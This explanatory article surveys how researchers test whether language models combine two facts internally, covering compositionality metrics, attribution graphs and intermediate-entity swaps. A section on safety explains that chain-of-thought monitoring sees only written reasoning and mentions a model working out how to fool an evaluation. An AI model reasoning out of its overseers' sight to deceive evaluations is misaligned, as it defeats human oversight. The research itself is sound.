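# What behavioural tests of two-hop questions reveal about how language models combine facts internally

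## What is latent two-hop reasoning, and how can outsiders test for it?

The answer to a two-hop question depends on two facts, linked by an intermediate answer that the question does not name. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" depends on the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but it does not mention Texas. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, can write out the missing step before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). It can also reply "Austin" straight away. If it produced that reply by working out "Texas" internally and then recalling the capital of Texas, it has done latent two-hop reasoning, but the reply alone does not show whether this happened.

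The notation comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), where each fact is a triplet of two entities and the relation between them. A two-hop question rests on two such facts, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). In the paper's example, "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", e2 is the unnamed singer, Stevie Wonder.

| Symbol | Name | In the Dallas question |
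|---|---|---|
| e1 | head entity | Dallas |
| r1 | first relation | the state containing … |
| e2 | bridge entity | Texas |
| r2 | second relation | the capital of … |
| e3 | answer entity | Austin |

The first hop leads from e1 to e2 and the second from e2 to e3. Each relation works like a mathematical function. If r1(Dallas) = Texas and r2(Texas) = Austin, the answer to the whole question is r2(r1(Dallas)). This only works if each relation gives one result, so Yang and colleagues kept to facts with a single answer or one clearly best-known answer. "The capital of Texas" fits this rule, for example, but "a city in Texas" has too many possible answers.

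### Why the first hop has to come first

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It adds that token to the text and starts again at the first layer.

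Factual knowledge seems to be stored mostly in the MLPs, with any one fact concentrated in a few neighbouring layers. The order of those layers matters when a model must answer at once. If the link from Dallas to Texas is in layer 10 and the link from Texas to Austin is in layer 20, the model can use the first and then the second. If the two are swapped, the model produces "Texas" only at layer 20, and the computation cannot go back to layer 10 to turn "Texas" into "Austin".

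Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) applied this argument in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. Layer order alone should therefore leave a model with about 50% accuracy on two-hop questions, and probably more, since a model may store some facts in several places. Accuracy far below 50% needs some further explanation.

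There is direct evidence for the order too. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two entities inside six models whose internals are public. In one of these, the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17. These averages cover only questions that the model answered correctly and where the researchers could find the entities. The bridge entity appeared at the last token of the head entity, and the answer at the last token of the prompt. So in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model would work out Texas at "Dallas" and Austin at "is".

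Models may not work through longer chains of facts in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied two smaller open models on questions of up to four hops. On the longer questions, the final answer often became readable as early as the intermediate entities, or earlier. They propose that the early layers retrieve many related facts, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select from them. They saw no such inversion on two-hop questions, so "first Texas, then Austin" remains a fair working description for the Dallas question.

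Writing the step down removes the problem of order, because once the model has written "Texas", that word enters the first layer as ordinary input and every layer can process it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only this way. So a calculation with enough successive steps has to pass through the written text, where people can read it.

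Questions about state capitals interest people who work on AI safety because developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, which can only catch what a model writes down. In its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes keeping this monitoring workable as a core goal and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, the much longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful act would probably have to be written out too. They add that trivia is an imperfect stand-in for such reasoning, because a model working out how to fool an evaluation may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt and would not need to recall them from memory.

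The fixed order of layers also has exceptions now. Astra has a "looped" design, which runs hidden states through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. In a reply included in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the company had limited its use of the technique. Even a little looping could matter for two-hop questions, because a fact stored in layer 10 that came too early to be used on the first pass might be usable on the second. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* offers roughly this hypothesis for Astra's strong results. The open models that Biran and colleagues and Liu and colleagues examined have no loops.

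### Other ways to arrive at "Austin"

A correct answer is weak evidence of latent reasoning, because a model can get to it without ever representing Texas.

The model may have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which it can learn because the two names appear together in a great many training documents. In effect, it treats "capital of the state containing" as a single relation from e1 to e3. Biran and colleagues looked for such links by deleting the first relation from the prompt. Their example was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A model that also answers Yoko Ono to "The spouse of Imagine is" has probably linked the song to her directly, since the shortened prompt makes no sense as a question.

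A model may answer a two-hop question correctly by guessing from the wording. "The capital of the state" narrows the answer to a few dozen cities, some far more famous than others. A model that guesses this way doesn't use the head entity, so researchers can test for it by removing that entity from the prompt. Biran and colleagues excluded any question the model still answered correctly when given only a prompt like "The spouse of the performer is".

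The last case, which is easier to miss, involves phrases so common that they work as names. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives the example of asking on what day of the month the 17th US president was born. The question appears to have two hops, from the number to Andrew Johnson and from Johnson to his birthday. But writers refer to presidents by number so often that a model can treat "17th US president" as another name for Andrew Johnson and then only has to recall the birthday. The bridge entity is present here, unlike in the other two cases, but the model has done little more than answer a one-hop question. Greenblatt left such questions out. A typical item in his test asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and people don't use "the age at which Tesla died" as a name for a number.

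A model can use several of these routes at once. Yang and colleagues expect a model's answer to come from a mixture of procedures, ranging from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning, with several routes adding to the probability of the same word. It is therefore often a mistake to ask whether a single answer came from reasoning or memorisation.

The difference still has practical consequences. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it places Dallas in Oklahoma. A model that combines facts should now name Oklahoma City as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but a model with a stored link will still answer Austin, because the edit didn't change that link. Yang and colleagues raise this as a general problem for model editing, since correcting the basic facts will never be enough if models recall complex facts whole.

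### What to count

The simplest score would be the share of two-hop questions that a model gets right. That score mixes up two kinds of failure, since a model that has never learned the capital of Texas will miss the Dallas question however well it combines facts. So researchers first ask about each fact separately ("Which state contains Dallas?", "What is the capital of Texas?") and keep only the questions where the model gets both right. The basic measure is accuracy on what remains:

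accuracy given both facts = (two-hop questions right, both facts known) ÷ (all two-hop questions with both facts known)

The compositionality gap is 1 minus this number, or the share of questions that the model misses even though it knows both facts. Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and later work such as *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses it.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions without CoT. It knows both single facts for 60 of them and gets 24 of those 60 right. It lacks at least one fact for the other 40 but still gets 3 right. Its raw score is 27%, its accuracy given both facts is 24 out of 60, or 40%, and its compositionality gap is 36 out of 60, or 60%. In Liu and colleagues' counts, Llama 3 8B got 609 right and 420 wrong among the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, a gap of about 41%.

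The model got 3 of the 40 two-hop questions right despite failing at least one of the single questions behind each, so it is hard to see how it could have combined the two facts. Most likely it took a shortcut or got lucky, and presumably it did the same on some of the other 60. If 10 of the 24 correct answers there came from stored links or guesses, combination would account for only 14 of the 60, although the measured gap would be the same.

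Other errors can make the gap look wider than it is. A fact counts as "known" if the model gave the right answer when asked, usually once and in one phrasing. If the model guesses one of the facts correctly, a question can be included in the 60 that does not belong there. An awkwardly worded two-hop question can also cause a model to fail when it would have answered a plainer version correctly. A gap measured without any control for shortcuts is therefore hard to interpret, and experiments are needed to find out how much the controls change it.

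### Testing from outside and from inside

The tests described so far are behavioural, meaning they need only questions and the model's answers. Anyone with access to a model can run them. Outsiders have to rely mostly on such tests for the leading commercial models, because the companies do not let them see hidden states. Researchers at Redwood Research, in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, want AI companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, which would give outsiders more evidence.

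Behavioural testers can delete parts of a question, as in the "Imagine" checks, or swap Dallas for a city in another state and see whether the answer changes to match. Some companies also let customers train a model further without giving them access to its internals. Balesni and colleagues used such a service to train OpenAI's GPT-4o on facts about invented people, which could not have been in its earlier training data, and then asked it two-hop questions about them.

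The tester has to make sure that the model answers without reasoning in writing first. Subramani told Astra to give its final answer on the first token, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 of Astra's answers. This is about as reliable as an outside test gets, though it depends on OpenAI's own count. Greenblatt's test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro was harder to control because users cannot switch off the model's reasoning. He wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would go straight to the answer, and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in writing that the service did not return, in which case his scores for it are too high.

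Researchers who have the model itself can read or alter its hidden states. The logit lens converts a hidden state from a middle layer directly into probabilities over words, as if that layer were the last. Researchers can then check whether "Texas" ranks high while the model processes the Dallas question. Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt or layer, then runs the rest of the computation to see whether the output changes.

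Neither method is conclusive on its own. The logit lens fails to give plausible readings on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Even when the bridge entity is readable, the model may not be using it. Biran and colleagues could often find it even when the model answered incorrectly. In Llama 3 8B, they found it at the head entity in 46% of the correct cases and 46% of the incorrect ones. Patching comes closer to showing what the model uses, but it inserts a state that the model did not produce at that point by itself. Anthropic, which has full access to its own models, built another tool, the attribution graph, and applied it to the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

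## What does the Dallas-Texas-Austin attribution graph show?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. When they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. They concluded that the model reached this answer in two steps, through Texas, and that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time.

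Lindsey and colleagues started from an attribution graph, which shows which parts of the model's activity on this one prompt appear to influence which others. Because the graph describes a stand-in for Haiku, they then changed the activity inside Haiku itself to see whether it responded as the graph predicted.

### How the researchers made the graph

An MLP consists of neurons, units that each produce a single number. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to learn much from a list of active neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features replace Haiku's neurons. Each feature is active on only a small share of text, and people can often see what that text has in common, such as a mention of Texas.

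*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, explains how the features work. Each reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training pushes the features to reproduce the original MLP outputs while keeping few of them active at once. In the Haiku version, an average of about 235 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

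The researchers close this gap for each prompt separately by adding error nodes, which hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the reconstructed ones. Nobody can interpret an error node, and the graph does not show what caused it. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from Haiku's run, so the stand-in moves information between tokens in the same proportions as the real model. With these corrections, the stand-in's output matches Haiku's exactly, but only on that prompt.

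Holding the attention patterns fixed (along with the scaling factors that the model applies between layers) makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

influence of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

If a Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a Texas feature, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. Each such contribution is one edge in the graph, and the Texas feature's total input is the sum of these contributions.

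Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning program removes the unimportant ones. It scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, then multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If Dallas features supplied half the input to the Texas features, and the Texas features supplied 40% of the input to Austin, that path would have a strength of 20%. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

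In the last step, the researchers read samples of text that activate each feature, then manually group features that seem to have the same function. Their "capital" group includes features for the English word and others that respond to its equivalents in Chinese, Turkish or Hindi. The "Texas" group contains features for various Texas topics, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. They put one feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas in a "say Austin" group because its main effect on this prompt was to make the word "Austin" more likely.

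Another researcher might have grouped some of these features differently, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams are subjective simplifications. But they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

### The two-step route and the shortcut

In the finished diagram, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from features for the word "state". In parallel, the "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the names of many capitals more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both make "Austin" more likely, both directly and by activating the "say Austin" group. The shortcut is a separate edge from Dallas straight to "say Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues do not say how much of the answer comes through it.

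The second hop looks more like a sum of two influences than a single lookup. Texas features alone would fit "Houston" as well as "Austin", and "say a capital" features alone would also fit "Sacramento". The model answers "Austin" because both sets of features support it. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement when a small 18-layer model recalled a single fact to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path promoted sports in general, another promoted basketball in particular, and their effects added up. The second hop in the Dallas graph may therefore be ordinary recall of one fact, except that the model had to supply "Texas" itself.

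### Suppressing parts of the model

The researchers tested the graph on the real Haiku by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting each feature to minus two times its normal activity. The table gives the resulting next-word probabilities from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Group suppressed | Leading next words |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
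| Texas | no word above 11%; Austin 6% |
| Capital | Texas 66% |
| Say a capital | Texas 76%; Austin 1% |
| State | Austin 91% |

When Dallas was suppressed, Haiku still named state capitals, but of the wrong states. When either of the capital groups was suppressed, it tended to name the state instead. These failures are what one would expect if the two paths did separate jobs. The other groups' activity also changed roughly as predicted. Suppressing Dallas shut down the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" mostly intact.

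The Texas row is the most informative about the shortcut. If the direct route from Dallas were enough by itself, Austin should have remained likely, but its probability fell to 6%. However, setting the Texas features to a negative value both removes them and suppresses whatever they normally support, including Austin. The two-step route clearly matters a great deal for this answer, but we can't tell from this experiment how often Haiku would answer correctly with the shortcut alone.

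The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model. The researchers apply each change up to a chosen layer and hold the MLP outputs before that point at the changed values, so the direct effects on other features up to that layer have to match the graph. The real model can depart from the prediction only after that layer, which is why Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effects on Haiku's output.

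### Replacing Texas with California

Suppression is also limited as evidence because many kinds of damage could make a model lose the right answer. A replacement experiment tests a more specific prediction. If Haiku uses its representation of Texas to find Austin, replacing that representation with the one for California should make it answer Sacramento.

To find the California features, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same layout, with California and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding positions. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, although the prompt still named Dallas. This experiment changed the intermediate step directly, whereas changing the city in the prompt tests only the model's behaviour.

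They repeated this with four other places. In every case they set the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity.

| Replacement for Texas | City in the source prompt | Injection strength | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing 66% |
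| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

The three replacements that were not US states needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism Haiku uses for a prompt about a state. That seems plausible, but the stronger injections are also weaker evidence, because a strong enough injection of China features might produce "Beijing" by association, regardless of how Haiku normally answers the Dallas question. The two US replacements are more convincing because they needed only modest injections.

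All five results are also consistent with the injected features already encoding the capital. Perhaps the "California" features are partly "Sacramento" features, and the experiment swapped one answer for another. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing Texas features that were not specific to Austin, but labels based on samples of text can't rule it out. Anthropic researchers returned to the problem in 2026 with newer models.

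### How far to trust the graph

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". The Dallas graph is therefore good evidence that Haiku can combine two facts internally, but poor evidence of how often it does. A failed graph wouldn't show that the model took a shortcut, because the method may just have missed the mechanism.

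A more basic concern is that the replacement model could reach the right outputs in a different way from Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Direct effects in the graph may be too weak to matter in Haiku, where other mechanisms can overwhelm them, and multi-step effects, which pass through several features, may not exist in Haiku at all. This concern applies to the Dallas claim because Dallas → Texas → Austin is one of these multi-step effects.

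To test how well the graph reflects the model, Ameisen and colleagues compared its estimates of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the stand-in model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". They also note that they usually tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

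One of the researchers' examples shows how a replacement model can distort a chain of facts. The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" calls for "Denmark". In a simpler kind of replacement model, whose features write only to their own layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two sets then reinforced each other over many layers. The kind used for Haiku compresses this into a few early features. This makes the graph much easier to read, but hides any similar back-and-forth between city and country in the real model.

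Because the graph copies its attention patterns from the model, it also can't show why the model attended to "Dallas", only that information moved from there to the end of the prompt. On some questions, why the model attends where it does is the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature marking the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They believe attention was not central in the examples they published, and the interventions on Texas support this for the Dallas question. But those interventions held the attention patterns fixed, so they leave out any part that changes in attention might have played in the response.

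### Repeating the example in open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose internals are public. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes the result for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features. The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so neither the intermediate step nor the shortcut is unique to Haiku.

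The review calls these graphs "execution traces" because each one records how a model handled a single prompt. A Dallas graph can't show whether the model has a general procedure for finding any state's capital. Later researchers have addressed this by running the experiment on many states.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested feature swaps in Gemma 2 using all 50 US states. For each ordered pair of states, the experimenters suppressed the features for the first, amplified those for the second, and checked whether the model now gave the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs. The experimenters could change which groups of features they steered when another combination worked better for a pair, which makes success more likely. On the other hand, some failures probably involve capitals that Gemma often doesn't name even without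 intervention, so a swap is unlikely to produce them.

Language models can now label attribution graphs, which also makes it practical to study more of them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested an automated pipeline on 100 two-hop questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the bridge entity and 50 with a country. The pipeline found a group of features for the bridge entity for 97 of the questions. For two others, the graph contained such a feature but the pipeline had not grouped it, and for the last, the feature was missing from the pruned graph. Doubling the group's activity made the correct answer more likely, and setting it to zero made it less likely.

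This held for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong. So a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed at the first hop. It may have found the state and used it, but too weakly to make the right capital the top answer. This fits the finding by Biran and colleagues that the bridge entity is often readable even when the answer is wrong, and also shows that the entity still has some effect in those cases.

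### Finding the same steps in ordinary neurons

All these graphs use features that have to be trained, and the training might produce a tidy "Texas" step that the original model lacks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing the neurons that the model already has. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and a set of 50 questions about state capitals.

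For the Dallas question, the researchers' method identified 257 influential neurons. They selected 23 whose descriptions, written by another language model, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those in Haiku, which is somewhat less surprising because the researchers chose so few of the neurons by hand and already knew which groups Anthropic had reported.

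The interventions are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "state" group in Haiku also had little effect, leaving Austin's probability at 91%. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

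The labels are also only rough summaries of the individual neurons in each group. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. The second is in layer 5, so the step from city to state may already be under way there, within the "Dallas" group. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

Researchers disagree about whether neurons work as well as learned features for this kind of analysis. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two and found features better on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison included only neurons above a certain activity level and did not try tracing influence through neurons with the full method. Using a different way of scoring influence, they needed about as few neurons as learned features to account for Llama's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.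 They also point out that neurons require no approximation and so leave no error nodes. The dispute matters little for the Dallas question because both approaches find the Texas step. If that step were an artefact of training the features, it should have vanished when Arora and colleagues used neurons instead.

*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, automates the grouping and labelling of neurons. Its graph for the Dallas question in Llama contains dozens of groups, and some with relevant labels have almost no effect on their own. For example, steering the group labelled "western state capitals" left Austin at 96.5%, and steering "state capitals broad" left it at 94.9%. Perhaps several groups have the same function and the others compensate when one is steered, or perhaps some of the labels are wrong. Either way, a fitting label doesn't necessarily mean that the answer depends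 on the group.

### Swapping the intermediate step in newer Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, tests newer Claude models without building an attribution graph. It uses the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, which treats each layer as if it were the last. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer affects the words the model produces, now or later in the text, and averages this over a thousand prompts. This gives each word its own direction in the hidden state. Researchers can then exchange two words by swapping the amounts of activity along their directions, leaving everything else unchanged.

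On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

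In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate, "ant" for "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, "6" for "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model evidently needed further layers to turn the animal into a number. If the direction for "ant" already included a little of "6", the first swap would not be evidence of a second step, but both swaps should then have taken effect at the same depth.

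Another of their experiments, designed for a different purpose, is relevant to the same objection. They took prompts that name a country and ask for its capital, language or continent, and made the same swap of "France" for "China" in each. The model responded with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. A representation of China that only had "Beijing" attached to it would not explain the other two answers. Over a wider set of 192 trials, which also included months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. Swaps were most reliable for countries and worked poorly for numbers.

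The researchers also checked that their results did not depend on having used the lens to find the intermediate. They built a separate representation of the intermediate by averaging the model's activity over prompts that imply it in different ways, then split this representation into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on just 6% when they stopped it from affecting the first part.

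The failed swaps in these experiments are harder to interpret. The model may have reached its answer by a shortcut that the swap did not affect, or the swap may have replaced only part of the intermediate entity. The second explanation is possible because the basic lens has directions only for words that form a single token, and the researchers consider it an incomplete picture of what the model represents.

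## What does changing the entity in the question prove?

Outsiders can change the city in the prompt, even though they cannot swap the Texas features inside a commercial model for California ones. If a model answers "Austin" when the question names Dallas and "Sacramento" when it names Oakland, its answer depends on the city, so it cannot be guessing from the words "the capital of the state" alone. Deleting the city from the prompt also tests for this kind of guess.

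In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, two-hop questions, then replaced the head entity with one that has a different bridge entity. For 7.9% of the questions, the model's answer should have changed but didn't, so the head entity probably had little to do with those answers.

Answers that do change are harder to interpret, because a model that had stored a list pairing cities with capitals would also pass the test.

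| City in the question | Combining two facts | Looking up a stored list |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, so Austin | Austin |
| Houston | Texas, so Austin | Austin |
| Oakland | California, so Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia, so Atlanta | Atlanta |

Testing more cities doesn't help if the model has memorised the answer for each one, and ordinary text gives it plenty of chances to do so. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, searched Wikipedia for the starting entity and answer of 3,000 questions with two to four hops. For more than two thirds of the questions, both appeared in the same paragraph at least once.

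### Measuring each hop separately

Much of the later research builds on the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, who combined substitution in the prompt with measurements inside the model. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on the versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the types closest to the Dallas question, the model has to name the capital of a country identified by its president or national anthem.

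Researchers changed each prompt in two ways. Entity substitution replaces the head entity, so "the singer of 'Superstition'" becomes "the singer of 'Thriller'". Relation substitution keeps the song but replaces the first relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Neither new description refers to Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity in the original prompt. If the model works out the bridge entity, "Stevie" should be easier to find in its hidden state with the original prompt than with the altered one.

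Their entity recall score measures this with the logit lens:

entity recall at layer l = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) · W_U), read off at the first token of e2

Here x_l is the hidden state after layer l at the last token of the description ("Superstition"). LayerNorm rescales it, the matrix W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the Dallas question, the test would be whether "Texas" scores higher at the end of "the state containing Dallas" than at the end of "the state containing Oakland".

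For the second hop, they compared the two-hop prompt with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A model that uses what it knows about Stevie Wonder should respond to both in much the same way. If p2 and p1 are the probabilities that it assigns to every possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts, then:

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ p_i log q_i

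H is the cross-entropy, which is large when q gives a low probability to tokens that p makes likely. A higher consistency score therefore means the two sets of probabilities are more alike.

The researchers then nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises entity recall fastest and checked whether consistency rose as well. More precisely, they counted a success for the second hop when

d/dα consistency(x_l + α∇recall(x_l)) > 0 at α = 0

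Anyone can write the substituted prompts, and calculating the consistency score requires only the model's output probabilities, though for the whole vocabulary. Measuring entity recall requires reading the model's hidden states, and the second-hop test requires changing them. An outsider could therefore repeat only part of this study on a commercial model.

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at the layer where that share was highest.

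| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Relation substitution is the stricter test of the first hop. The word "Superstition" might make "Stevie" more likely just because the song and its singer are associated, whatever the question asks. Relation substitution keeps the song in both prompts, so this association cannot account for the whole difference. The result is weaker in the two smaller models but remains above chance.

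The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why Press and colleagues had earlier found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger models.

With entity substitution, both hops succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46% of cases for the 7B model, compared with a chance level of 25%. That baseline assumes each hop succeeds half the time. The separate success rates were 71% and 64%, so both hops would succeed together in about 45% of cases if they were independent. The comparison is rough because the peak rates come from different layers, but the joint figure seems to add little information to the two separate ones.

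The averages also hide large differences between types of question. Yang and colleagues counted a type as showing strong evidence if both hops succeeded on more than 64% of its prompts, which is what two independent rates of 80% would give. The 70B model had the most types that met this standard, 12 of 52 (23%). One type, which asks for the national anthem of the country with a given capital, met it at every model size and with both kinds of substitution.

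### Why "above chance" is a weak result

These tests record only whether a score went up, not by how much. Suppose a stored link from Dallas already gives "Austin" a probability of 90%, and strengthening "Texas" brings the output slightly closer to the one-hop response. That prompt counts as a success for the second hop, just as it would if the answer had come entirely through Texas. A success rate of 64% therefore doesn't mean that the model used the bridge entity to answer 64% of the questions.

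Yang and colleagues say that the route they studied may not be the one that largely determines the output. They also think their figures could be too low, because they followed the effect of one layer at a time, and a model may spread the work over several layers and tokens. Their results are good evidence that a two-step route exists in LLaMA-2 for some kinds of question, but they can't show how much that route contributed to any particular answer.

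### Questions about facts the model gets wrong

Most two-hop tests only include questions for which the model knows both facts. But some of the questions they exclude could be more informative, because a model's mistakes can show whether it combined two facts or recalled an answer directly.

Suppose a model reliably places El Paso in New Mexico, though the city is in Texas, close to the border. The model also correctly gives Santa Fe as the capital of New Mexico. A tester then asks it for the capital of the state containing El Paso, with no written reasoning.

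| How the model gets its answer | Answer |
|---|---|
| Combines its own two beliefs | Santa Fe |
| Recalls a link learned from accurate text | Austin |
| Guesses from "capital of the state" | the same famous capital for any city |

Suppose a model believes that El Paso is in New Mexico, meaning only that it reliably gives that answer. If it then names Santa Fe as the capital of El Paso's state, this wrong answer would be better evidence of latent reasoning than a correct answer about Dallas. Accurate documents have no reason to present Santa Fe as the capital of El Paso's state, so the model is unlikely to have memorised that answer. The test needs only questions and answers, so outsiders could run it on any model.

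The natural score would be the share of such questions on which the model's two-hop answer follows from its false belief. It should include only questions where the model knows the second fact about the wrong entity and the right and wrong entities lead to different answers.

It also needs a control. The text that led the model to misplace El Paso may also have linked the city directly to Santa Fe, perhaps because the two often appear together in writing about the region. A tester could check how often the model answers "Santa Fe" for nearby Texan cities that it places correctly. If it did so for 5% of the correctly placed cities but 60% of the misplaced ones, the false belief would be the likely cause.

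An answer of "Austin" would be harder to interpret. It could come from a stored link between the city and Austin, or the wording of the two-hop question could have led the model to the right state after all. The tester should therefore ask for the first fact in several ways and keep only the mistakes that persist. A strong model may leave few of these, because it will rarely put a well-known city in the wrong state and may only be guessing about an obscure one.

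The closest published test is probably from Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. Their example is "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" If a model names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best movie, its answer to the full question should match the runtime it gives for that film. They call this compositional consistency.

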